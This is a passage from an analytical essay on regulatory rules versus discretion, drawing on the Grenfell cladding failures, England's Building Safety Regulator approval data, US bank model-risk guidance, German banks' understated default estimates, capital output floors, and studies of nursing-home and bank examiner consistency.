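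Anyone could read the Class 0 rule, but the best evidence against it was in a confidential file. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of fixed rules, that a bad rule is at least public. Correction was slow even after the danger was obvious. England banned combustible materials in the external walls of new tall residential buildings in 2018 but did not remove the old rating from the guidance until 2025.

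The 2001 test had already found the fault, so more testing would not have been enough. The missing safeguard was a duty to publish the result and either change the guidance or publicly explain why not, by a fixed date. A national record of cladding fires would also have helped, because fires in Britain and abroad had been warning signs since 1991.

### How Celotex passed its test

A builder could have the whole wall tested instead of relying on the guidance's limits for individual materials. Technicians build a section of wall several meters high on a rig and light a fire at the bottom to simulate flames coming out of a window. The wall fails if sensors higher up get too hot too soon. The test is much more realistic than Class 0 because the materials burn together, but a pass applies only to the exact combination of materials tested.

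The insulation manufacturer Celotex wanted to sell its combustible foam, RS5000, for tall buildings. A wall containing the foam failed a fire test in early 2014. For a second test that year, Celotex added fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards at critical positions, and the wall passed. The Inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the laboratory that ran the test, was complicit, and that its report left out the boards. Celotex then marketed the foam as acceptable for buildings over 18 meters tall. The contractors at Grenfell used it behind the plastic-cored panels, a combination very different from the wall that had passed.

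A stricter pass mark would not have prevented this kind of gaming. An independent inspector could have caught it by checking every layer against the drawings as technicians built the rig, and by taking the wall apart afterwards. A second laboratory could have repeated the test with materials bought from an ordinary supplier, following only the published description. Without the hidden boards, the wall might well have failed again.

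### A certifier with customers to keep

Most designers rely on certificates rather than reading raw test reports. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that assesses construction products, issued an important certificate for the Grenfell panels in 2008. It stated that the panel could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface. Arconic, the manufacturer, had test results showing that the panels performed much worse when bent into box-like "cassettes", the form the contractors used at Grenfell. The Inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed the extent of this danger from the market.

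But the Inquiry also found that the BBA's procedures were neither wholly independent nor rigorous. The BBA had to attract and keep the manufacturers that paid it, and the Inquiry described an ingrained willingness to accommodate them instead of insisting on high standards. This is a form of capture, and experiments that changed who paid an auditor suggest that such pressure also affects other organizations. To detect capture, a regulator could have taken a random sample of certificates, demanded all the test results each manufacturer held, and compared them with the claims in the certificate.

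The last safeguard was the local council's building control department, which had to decide whether the refurbishment met the regulations. It did not properly examine the design or the choice of materials. The architect, contractors and fire engineers had each assumed that someone else was responsible for the safety of the walls.

Grenfell is therefore evidence against both approaches. Class 0 was a precise rule that measured the wrong thing, and it gave companies and officials something to cite. The same law also contained a sensible broad duty, B4, which did not depend on Class 0. Anyone who had asked whether these panels would resist fire at that height should have rejected them, but none of the professionals who could have stopped the project did. Replacing the guidance with B4 alone would have left the decision to the same people, and a better fire rating would have helped only if the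 tests behind it had been done honestly.

### Seven teams predict one fire

A fire engineer can use a computer model to predict how a fire would behave in a particular building, instead of relying on a crude rating like Class 0. In 2006, researchers tested how well experts do this by setting fire to a furnished apartment in a tower block in Dalmarnock, Glasgow. Before the fire, they gave seven teams a detailed description of the room and its contents and asked each to predict what would happen. Rein, Torero and colleagues compared the predictions with the actual fire in the *Fire Safety Journal* in 2009.

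The predictions differed widely from one another and from what the instruments recorded, and the teams were generally poor at predicting how the fire would grow. Most used the same computer program, so much of the variation must have come from the assumptions they fed into it, such as how quickly the sofa would burn. Researchers who already knew the result could later match the measurements much more closely by adjusting these assumptions.

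In an ordinary project, only one team makes the prediction, so the council never sees how much another team's would have differed. An engineer who knows what answer the client needs may also be able to reach it with assumptions that each look reasonable. The exercise covered one fire inside one apartment with the software of 2006, so it does not give an error rate for fire engineering today, and it did not test cladding. Engineers can also avoid part of the problem by designing for a severe fire instead of predicting the likely one. But the exercise is strong evidence that a council should not accept a single prediction without seeing how much the answer changes with the assumptions. Regulators could keep track of the problem by repeating the exercise every few years, with the teams submitting their predictions before the fire.

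### England's new regulator

After Grenfell, England gave control of higher-risk buildings, mainly tall residential blocks, to a new Building Safety Regulator. Work on such a building can't start until the regulator has examined and approved the design at "gateway 2". At "gateway 3", after the work is complete, the applicant must show that the work meets the regulations and that the building is safe to occupy.

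The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives these gateway 2 decisions for the 12 weeks to November 1, 2026.

| Type of work | Approved | Rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| Repairs to external walls | 113 | 9 | 93% |
| Internal refurbishment | 199 | 19 | 91% |
| Hospitals and other health service buildings | 18 | 3 | 86% |
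| Total | 370 | 33 | 92% |

These rates leave out invalid applications, which fail the regulator's initial checks, and those that applicants withdraw. For May 11 to August 1, the latest period with published totals, FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors, reports 340 decisions with an approval rate of 82%. Another 300 applications were invalid or withdrawn, 257 of them for internal refurbishments. Including these, the regulator approved about 44% of the applications it closed.

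The approval rate rose most for new buildings and conversions. Fire Safety Matters' *“Gateway 2 approvals rise to 82%” reports Building Safety Regulator* (2026) gives a rate of 39% for the 12 weeks to August 2025 and 91% a year later. Over the same period, the median time to approve an application fell from 43 weeks to 22.

An approval rate depends on both the quality of the applications and the strictness of the assessors. Suppose that 39 of every 100 designs were safe in the first year and the assessors judged every one correctly, so the approval rate was 39%. A year later, the rate would rise to 91% if 91 of every 100 designs were safe and the assessors were just as accurate. It would also rise to 91% if still only 39 were safe and the assessors wrongly approved 52 of the others. The same published rate could therefore mean that builders have learned what the law requires or that the regulator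 has stopped doing its job.

There is some evidence for the better explanation, that designs have improved. In August 2025 the regulator set up an Innovation Unit for new buildings, which brought engineers and fire specialists in-house, gave applicants account managers and created a panel to make decisions more consistent. The regulator has also published guidance on common shortcomings. Applicants who get earlier and clearer advice should send in better designs. But assessors who work closely with applicants and face pressure to approve homes faster may also become more lenient, and the figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

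The approval rate also depends on which applications the regulator counts. NFRC's *Navigating Gateway Two* (2026), from a roofing trade body, reports that of 39 decisions by the Innovation Unit between November 2025 and January 2026, 56% were invalid, 18% were rejections and 13% were approvals. Counting only approvals and rejections would raise the approval rate from 13% to about 42%. The 91% for the summer leaves out invalid and withdrawn applications, and it is unclear whether the 39% from a year earlier does too.

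Other practices can also reduce the number of rejections. In December 2025 the Building Safety Regulator said it was managing complex or contested older applications "to resolution, rather than being rejected". Some approvals come with requirements that the builder must meet later. Both practices may be sensible, since a building is just as safe if the designer corrects a dangerous wall after a phone call as after a rejection. But the number of serious faults assessors found, and how many of those the designers corrected, would be a much better measure of rigor than the number of approvals.

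Even those counts would miss the faults that nobody found. To estimate them, a separate team could re-examine a random sample of applications without knowing the original decisions. If the team found serious faults in 2% of approved designs in both 2025 and 2026, the rise in approvals would suggest that applications had improved. If the share rose from 2% to 10%, the regulator would have become too lenient. The regulator could also plant known faults in test applications to see how many its assessors catch.

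Completed buildings cannot yet show whether failures are noticed in time. By November 2026, no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached gateway 3, although builders were working on 24,689 homes in such projects. The regulator is expanding its site inspections and plans to publish enforcement data. To check walls, inspectors need to visit a random sample of sites before the cladding goes on, while they can still see whether the insulation and fire barriers match the approved design.

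## Bank models: do firms use their freedom to understate risk?

Banking offers some of the best evidence on whether firms understate risk when doing so saves them money. When a bank estimates the chance that a company will default within a year, anyone with access to the records can check the estimate twelve months later, whereas a building regulator may wait ten years to learn whether a wall leaks.

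Banks have two kinds of freedom. Guidance on model risk lets them decide how thoroughly to check the models they use to price loans, detect fraud or forecast losses. Capital rules let some of them use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses. The incentives differ because a bank loses its own money if its fraud model is poor, but can get a lower capital requirement if its credit model is overoptimistic.

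### Effective challenge

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which became known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. Those people need the right incentives, enough technical skill and enough influence. A validator whose bonus depends on trading profits lacks the right incentives, and a junior analyst whom the traders can ignore lacks influence.

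Under SR 11-7, validators examined a model's design, monitored it in use and compared its predictions with what happened. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, it predicts about 20 defaults, and the bank should find out why if 35 borrowers default instead.

Much of SR 11-7 was already principle-based. It told banks to fit their checks to the importance and complexity of each model, and validators' independence depended on what they did as well as on whom they reported to. But it also contained a few fairly fixed requirements, such as reviewing every model at least once a year, which an examiner could check from the date on a file.

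### The looser guidance of 2026

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The law firm Davis Polk calls the new approach "more principles-based". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is less specific about almost everything else.

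| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Review each model at least once a year | Timing and depth depend on the model; a bank may only need to list and monitor immaterial models |
| Use before validation | Possible with other controls if validation isn't feasible, for example because data are scarce | Possible with other controls, for example if there is an urgent business need |
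| Independence | Validators generally should not have built or used the model, or have a stake in the result | Challengers need enough independence to stay objective; the rigor of the review matters more than how the bank organizes it |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate", without a more specific test |
| Scope | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
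| Enforcement | Banks should meet the "supervisory expectations" in the guidance | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The change in enforcement may matter most. The new text states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote allows supervisors to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". Suppose a bank has not validated its mortgage model for three years. Under SR 11-7, an examiner could cite the missed annual reviews. Now the examiner has to argue that the neglect made the bank unsafe, which is harder to show before the model fails. Examiners may also disagree about what counts as unsafe, since federal and state examiners already differ in how strictly they rate the same banks.

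Dropping the annual review may do little harm at a small bank with a few simple models. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that SR 11-7 did not require them to validate their models every year. The new text also treats models built to meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier, so a bank that follows it should still check its capital models closely. SR 26-2 has been in force for less than eight months, and there is no evidence yet on whether banks' models have become better or worse.

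SR 26-2 applies to older kinds of AI but leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions on a bank's behalf, because both are new and changing quickly. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information about banks' use of AI, but they do not seem to have done so by early December.

In the meantime, the OCC has acted on its own. On November 4, 2026, it gave its examiners a framework for assessing these systems, which it calls "super intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The framework suggests rating a system by what could happen if it fails, not by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues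 Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

### The London Whale

Even the stricter guidance did not ensure effective challenge. In 2012, the year after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that competitors called him the "London Whale".

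In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was exceeding its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank then switched to a new model. The switch cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to a later US Senate inquiry, but did not make its positions any safer.

JPMorgan's own investigation, published in 2013, found that staff ran the new model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets. One formula, meant to measure how much a rate had moved, mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4% to 6%, the spreadsheet gave 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, instead of 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The error made markets look half as volatile as they were. The bank's reviewers had required only limited testing against past results, and may have hurried because the office wanted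 the model approved.

The formula was probably an honest mistake, but people have little reason to look for a mistake that solves their problem. SR 11-7 had warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, but SR 26-2 leaves that warning out. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and investigators chose this one because the losses were so large.

### How an estimate changes a capital requirement

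A much larger body of evidence comes from Germany. In 2007 German banks began applying the 2004 international capital agreement, which offered them two ways to calculate the capital needed for a loan. Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating has a risk weight of 100%, so the bank needs capital equal to 8% of the loan. Under the model-based approach, the risk weight depends on the bank's own estimate of the probability that the company will default within a year.

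Only large banks could afford the model-based approach. Of the 1,603 banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 applied to use it. These banks could not switch all their loans at once, because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio, such as loans to small firms or to a particular industry. A bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Some models took longer to approve because they lacked data or performed poorly, and supervisors could not examine hundreds of models at the same time. Banks generally had up to five years to finish switching, and they could not move individual loans in or out of an approved portfolio.

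During those years, the same bank had loans under both approaches and reported default probabilities for both. A low estimate reduced a loan's capital requirement if its portfolio had been approved, but not if the portfolio was still awaiting approval.

For example, suppose a company takes an unsecured loan of €10 million from each of two banks. The first bank estimates a 0.49% chance of default, but its portfolio is still waiting for approval, so it needs €800,000 of capital whatever it estimates. The second bank already uses its model for the loan and estimates 0.38%. The formula gives a risk weight of about 65%, so this bank needs €519,000. With an estimate of 0.49%, it would have needed about €585,000, so the lower estimate reduces its capital requirement by about €66,000.

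Both banks are estimating the probability that the same company will default. Under German loan contracts, a company that defaults on one loan is typically in default on all its loans, and the probability of default does not depend on the size of the loan or its collateral. The two estimates should therefore be very similar.

### Same company, same year, different estimate

Behn and colleagues studied loans of at least €1.5 million in the German central bank's register from 2008 to 2012. They compared the default probabilities that different banks reported for the same company in the same year. The reported probabilities were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. The gap remained after Behn and colleagues allowed for differences between banks in each year.

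For a typical loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5%, which means the uncorrected requirement was about 11% to 15% below the correct level.

A weakness of this comparison is that banks waiting for approval had a reason to be careful, because supervisors might reject an overly optimistic model. If banks erred on the side of caution while they waited, some of the gap would come from overestimated risk in the waiting portfolios rather than underestimated risk in the approved ones.

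Actual defaults help separate the two. In the waiting portfolios, banks predicted on average that 2.6% of loans would default, and 2.2% did, so they were somewhat cautious. In the approved portfolios, they predicted 1.8%, but 2.6% defaulted. These estimates were too low in all five years, which included a recession and a recovery. Caution in the waiting portfolios can therefore explain only part of the gap.

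The models in the approved portfolios were slightly better at telling risky companies from safe ones, as one would expect, since banks had to start with their best models. But a bank can rank its borrowers well and still report too low a probability of default for nearly all of them.

### Bigger errors where they saved more

Capital requirements rise steeply with the reported probability of default when it is close to zero and more slowly when it is higher, so a bank gains most by understating the risk of companies that already look safe. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups and calculated the capital that banks needed for each €100 of unsecured lending, first from the reported probabilities and then from actual default rates.

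| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the reported rate | Capital based on reports | Capital based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | Almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Across all four groups, banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, a 76% increase in their requirement for the unsecured part of these loans. About €24.4 billion of that was for the loans that banks reported as safest.

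The table probably exaggerates how much of the error was strategic. Even honest estimates contain random errors, so the group with the lowest estimates will include many loans whose risk a bank underestimated by chance. Defaults in that group would exceed the estimates even if no bank were deliberately understating risk. But random error should also make estimates in the riskiest group too high on average, and they were too low there as well. Random error can therefore explain only part of the pattern and part of the €34.7 billion.

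Sorting companies by an average of several banks' early estimates reduces this problem. In that comparison, underreporting was still greater for companies that looked safe, but the difference was much smaller. The gap between the two kinds of portfolio was about 6.8% larger for a company at the 25th percentile of risk than for one at the 75th.

Banks that were short of capital also reported lower default probabilities than better capitalized banks for the same company in the same year. Among the quarter of loans from the best capitalized banks, the underestimation disappeared and even reversed. Banks that depended more on income from lending, and so had more to gain, reported lower probabilities too. These results are harder to explain by chance. But the largest of the 45 banks understated default probabilities less than the others.

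### Did more freedom make it worse?

The model-based approach has a basic version, in which the bank estimates only the chance that a company will default, and an advanced version, in which it also estimates how much it would lose if the company did. If banks were exploiting their freedom, the mismatch between capital requirements and losses should be bigger under the advanced version.

On average, loans under the advanced version had lower risk weights but higher losses and higher interest rates. However, from 2010 to 2012, the error in the estimated default probability was larger under the basic version. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks with the advanced version may have preferred to lower their estimates of losses, which supervisors find harder to check. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the comparison uses simple averages, and there were too few loans to get reliable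 results after allowing for differences between companies and banks.

### How the banks might have been honestly wrong

The best argument for letting banks use their own models is that fixed risk weights are unfair to safe borrowers. If every company has a risk weight of 100%, a bank needs as much capital to lend to a stable company as to a shaky one, but it can charge the shaky one more interest. Capital requirements that track risk more closely should encourage banks to lend to safer companies.

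In Germany, the new approach appeared to lead banks to take on more risk than they reported. The banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and especially to companies with low reported probabilities of default. But the reported probabilities for those companies were the least accurate, so the loans were riskier than they looked. Behn and colleagues do not claim that the reform did more harm than good. Some companies may have benefited from the extra credit, and a full assessment would have to weigh that against the greater chance of bank failures.

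Defenders of the banks could also argue that the errors came from competition. For example, three banks might honestly estimate a company's chance of default at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7% when the true figure is 0.5%. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the cheapest loan and wins the business. The register then records only the 0.3% estimate, which is too low even though the three estimates are right on average.

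Interest rates are the main evidence against this explanation. If a bank believed that a company was safer than other banks thought, it should have charged that company less. Yet banks charged more for loans in approved portfolios, about 8.8% compared with 7.9% in waiting portfolios, and the difference also appeared in loans to the same company in the same year. This suggests that banks knew these loans were riskier than they reported. The evidence is indirect, because the register does not record interest rates. Behn and colleagues had to estimate them from repayments and companies' accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 of roughly 297,000 yearly loan records. They accept that competition may have caused some of the errors.

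In the approved portfolios, the errors were larger for loans that banks made in the year after the reform than for loans they made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 percentage point in 2010. The waiting portfolios showed no such difference. This counts against another possible explanation, that banks persuaded supervisors to approve their most optimistic models first, because old and new loans in the approved portfolios should then have had similar errors.

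The lower estimates also appeared in new loans. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio gained approval. Supervisors would easily have noticed such a change. A credit model combines figures from a company's accounts with softer information, such as the quality of its managers. A loan officer who hears that a company's best manager is about to leave may have less reason to record it if doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not accusing banks of outright fraud.

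Supervisors could easily have missed this because they looked at each model separately, which gave them fewer defaults to analyze, and they did not see the interest rates. The result fits Shleifer and Glaeser's argument that a refined rule can do worse than a crude one when cheating is hard to prove.

### American banks

American evidence suggests the same. Several banks often share a large loan, so researchers can compare their risk estimates for the same borrower. Matthew Plosser and João Santos did this in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, a 2014 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than the other lenders did. These banks' estimates also tracked the interest rates they charged less closely, as if the banks had left out information they used to set those rates.

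Competition for borrowers explains this result less easily than the German one, because all the banks in the comparison had joined the same loan. The result does not show that every bank with a model understates risk, because the comparison was between weaker and stronger banks and would have found no difference if all of them had been equally optimistic.

### A floor under the models

Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors, or models designed by supervisors, would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those models too. They still expect supervisors' models to be less biased than the banks' own. The European Central Bank chose closer inspection, launching a review of internal models in 2017 that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

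The international agreement of 2017 instead limits how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement. Under the agreement's output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard approach and €60 billion under its own models would therefore have to use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it would need €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

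A bank above the floor can still understate its risk. If an accurate model would give €95 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank reports €80 billion, it needs €6.4 billion of capital instead of €7.6 billion, and the floor makes no difference. A bank already at the floor gains nothing by reporting less risk, but the floor also makes a bank with very safe loans hold more capital than its risk warrants.

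The floor applies to the bank's total, so it can also miss errors on loans that look safe if the bank holds risky loans too. If a German bank had divided its unsecured lending equally between the safest and the riskiest groups in the table, its reports would imply €7.7 of capital for every €100 of lending, above the floor of €5.8. Based on actual defaults, it would need €10.2.

The agreement also sets a minimum default probability that banks can report, but for companies it is only 0.05%. In the safest German group, banks reported an average probability of 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%, so the minimum would have changed little.

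Countries have adopted the output floor at different speeds. In the European Union it started at 50% in 2025 and rose to 55% in 2026, and the law raises it in steps to 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, EU banks can calculate the floor with a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% for companies that have no credit rating, if the bank estimates their chance of default at 0.5% or less. A low estimate can therefore reduce both the floor and the model's result for those companies. Britain has postponed its version until January 1, 2027.

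The United States already had a stricter limit. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a large bank that uses its own models must also meet the standardized approach's capital requirement, which amounts to a floor of 100%. On March 19, 2026, US regulators proposed changes to their capital rules, including the standardized approach, according to the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026). Lowering the risk weights in that approach would also lower the floor.

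## Assessors with discretion: do they agree, and do they stay independent?

A capital floor applies no matter who examines the bank. Above that floor, two examiners may judge the same bank differently. Capture can also make an assessor lenient. Researchers have measured how often assessors of nursing homes and banks agree with each other. The best experiment on assessors' independence involved pollution auditors in India.

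### Thirty-one standards or a thousand rules

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) reported that precise rules produced less agreement than vague ones in nursing homes. The comparison of radar guns with "reasonable and prudent" driving suggests the opposite.

Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987. One required a "homelike environment" and another required staff to respect residents' dignity. In the United States, most inspectors had to check more than 1,000 federal and state regulations. Braithwaite and Braithwaite at first agreed with critics that nobody could apply the Australian standards consistently.

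To test whether inspectors agree, researchers sent an experienced nurse into each of about 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria while a government team of two or three people did its normal inspection. Without discussing it, the nurse and the team each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". Their ratings for the homelike environment matched in 88% of homes. For the total score across all 31 standards, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. On 12 of the standards, fewer than half of the homes passed, so easy passes do not explain the agreement.

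Three American studies had compared what two teams cited in the same homes.

| Place | Homes | Time between the two inspections | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | Both teams cited 8% of all the deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |

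The 0.93 and 8% figures measure different things. The American figures count only the faults that at least one team cited, while the Australian figure also reflects everything that both assessors passed. Suppose two teams check 500 rules, each cites ten breaches, and five of the breaches are the same. They agree on 490 rules, or 98%, but on only five of the 15 breaches, or 33%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.49.

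Timing may also explain some of the disagreement, since overlap was highest where both teams visited at once. But homes usually correct faults after an inspection, so a second team should find fewer, and in Tennessee it found twice as many. In Wisconsin, state inspectors cited three breaches at the more serious of the two levels they used, and the federal team that came later cited 28.

Another experiment in Wisconsin, which avoids comparing two countries, had five pairs of professionals rate the same nine homes on just 11 criteria, with a reliability coefficient of 0.78. In a separate sample of 65 homes, the correlation between ratings of this kind and the number of breaches that government inspectors cited was only 0.12. So American professionals could agree fairly well about a home's quality when they had a short list, but the official count of breaches was a poor indicator of it.

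### Why precise rules can add up to an unreliable inspection

Braithwaite and Braithwaite based their explanation on watching 103 inspections in the two countries. The main problem was lack of time. A team with 40 hours of inspectors' time can spend 77 minutes on each of 31 standards but only 2.4 minutes on each of 1,000 rules. American inspectors coped by forgetting many of the rules. One estimated that they repeatedly used about 10% of their state's regulations and never used most of the others. Which rules a team remembered depended on its members' professions and on local habit, so different teams checked different things.

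Inspectors generally noticed a problem first and then searched for a rule to cite. If staff had tied a resident to a chair without good reason, they might have broken separate rules on restraint, doctors' orders, freedom of movement and the resident's choices. One team might cite one of these rules and another might cite all four for the same incident. Which rules they cited could also determine whether the home faced serious consequences. Lawmakers had added rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but the long list increased it.

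At the end of an inspection, American teams ticked "met" for every rule they had not cited, often without having checked it. In one home, the food problems looked so bad that the team put off assessing them until a dietitian could come, and meanwhile recorded all the dietary rules as met. Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss each one, list the evidence for and against, and explain every rating to the home's managers.

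Detailed instructions for inspectors also made inspections easier to game. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number.

This evidence counts against long rulebooks more than against precise rules. Kaplow pointed out that a law's length is separate from whether it is a rule or a standard, and the Australian standards were both shorter and vaguer than the American regulations. The two systems also differed in how inspectors chose which residents to see, how much they relied on interviews and how large the homes were, and we can't tell from the study which difference mattered most. A list of 30 precise rules might have done as well as the Australian standards or better.

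Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledged that their conclusion might be wrong, because all the studies were small and had design flaws. They compared assessors only within the same Australian state and suspected serious inconsistency between states. The vague standards also came with much shared training. In Australia, 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on them.

The Australian inspectors may also have agreed because they did not look very hard. To check that residents controlled their own money, they asked how the home managed accounts, looked at some documents and talked to residents. Two teams doing this would usually reach the same verdict, but a full audit might have revealed theft that both had missed. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Inspectors on the first Australian visits consistently missed error rates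 like these. The Australian system was probably more reliable than the American one, but it was less valid for some faults.

### Two supervisors take turns

In the United States, state and federal supervisors rate many of the same banks on the same scale. Under a 1994 law, they take turns examining most state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The federal supervisor is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Because the schedule does not depend on a bank's condition, neither supervisor should consistently examine banks at worse times than the other.

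Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared these ratings from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and state supervisors 38%, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, although the paper describes federal downgrades as almost twice as frequent. At banks that the Federal Reserve examined, the ratio was 2.7 to 1. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades. The gap between federal and state supervisors was widest in the ratings of a bank's management, which probably leave the most room for judgment.

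In the nursing homes, two teams often noticed different faults, so a third team might have helped. The bank supervisors differed in a consistent direction, so averaging the verdicts of several state examiners would not remove the difference.

To investigate which supervisor was right when ratings differed, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether a wide gap between a bank's federal and state ratings predicted trouble later. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank". If the usual chance were 5%, for example, that bank's would be 7%. The result held after they allowed for the bank's average past rating and how much its supervisors disagreed in either direction.

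This suggests that state supervisors were too lenient, but in this test examiners determine the outcome as well as the prediction, because a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5. A federal examiner who was too pessimistic about a bank could both widen the gap and later label the bank a problem. Controlling for past ratings only partly corrects for this.

Bank failures are a more independent check. States with more lenient supervisors had higher rates of bank failure, and the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets there at bigger discounts. But a weak local economy could cause both leniency and failures. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher. Agarwal and colleagues accept that these comparisons between states do not prove that leniency caused the failures.

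### The state supervisors reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, objected to an earlier version of the study in a letter of March 15, 2012 (CSBS 2012). It complained that nobody had asked state supervisors for their view. It also argued that the study rested on a misunderstanding of how examinations work, because state and federal examiners share their findings, often visit together and can change a rating between visits. In a joint examination, both agencies decide the rating, whichever one leads.

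That is a fair criticism of treating each rating as one agency's work, but it does not explain the gap. If examiners often settle on ratings together, state-led and federal-led examinations should produce more similar results, so the true difference between the two sets of supervisors could be larger than the study found.

CSBS argued more convincingly that a harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one. It said state supervisors know local conditions and can often get a bank to fix a problem without a downgrade. That could explain why they became relatively more lenient when unemployment rose, but so could a desire to protect local jobs and lending. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing banks that had the same weakness and checking whether those that avoided a downgrade fixed it as quickly as those that were downgraded.

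### Did the revolving door make examiners lenient?

The letter also said it was insulting and unsupported to suggest that banks had captured their state supervisors. In the January 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had pointed out that most state supervisors depend on fees from the banks they examine, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for these examinations. Big banks pay more, and state supervisors were especially lenient towards them. The researchers saw this as a possible sign of capture but described their evidence as "far from conclusive".

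By April 2013, Agarwal and colleagues had tested several explanations and found no support for what they called the corruption hypothesis, which included the revolving door, where officials go easy on companies that might later hire them. They used the online résumés of former state examiners to calculate what share in each state had moved to jobs in finance. States with more of these moves were less lenient, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were trading leniency for jobs. The researchers concluded that banks hire good examiners.

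The test is too indirect to rule out a revolving-door effect, because it uses the same number to measure both an examiner's skill and the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer. If skilled examiners are stricter and also find jobs more easily, the effect of skill could hide a smaller effect of temptation. A better test would compare how individual examiners rated the bank that later hired them with how they rated other banks, using a second examiner's ratings as a benchmark.

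The pattern that first suggested capture through fees also appears in the 2013 version. State supervisors were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger. But large banks are also harder to understand and employ more local people, so fees may not explain the leniency.

*Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes two views of the revolving door, that it may distort supervisors' decisions and that it may help agencies attract skilled people. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that more regulators leave for private jobs during booms. An agency may therefore be short of experienced staff while banks are expanding.

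Experience seems to matter. State supervisors were closer to federal ones in strictness where more examiners had over five years' experience, and where a larger share of the budget went to training. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. These are comparisons between states, so other differences between the states could explain the results. They also concern general experience of examining banks. Long familiarity with one firm might have a different effect, because the examiner learns its weak points but may also come to trust its managers too much.

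### When a factory pays its own auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must hire a private auditor to measure it three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off those who filed false reports. But factories still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while taking all the measurements properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently skipped measurements.

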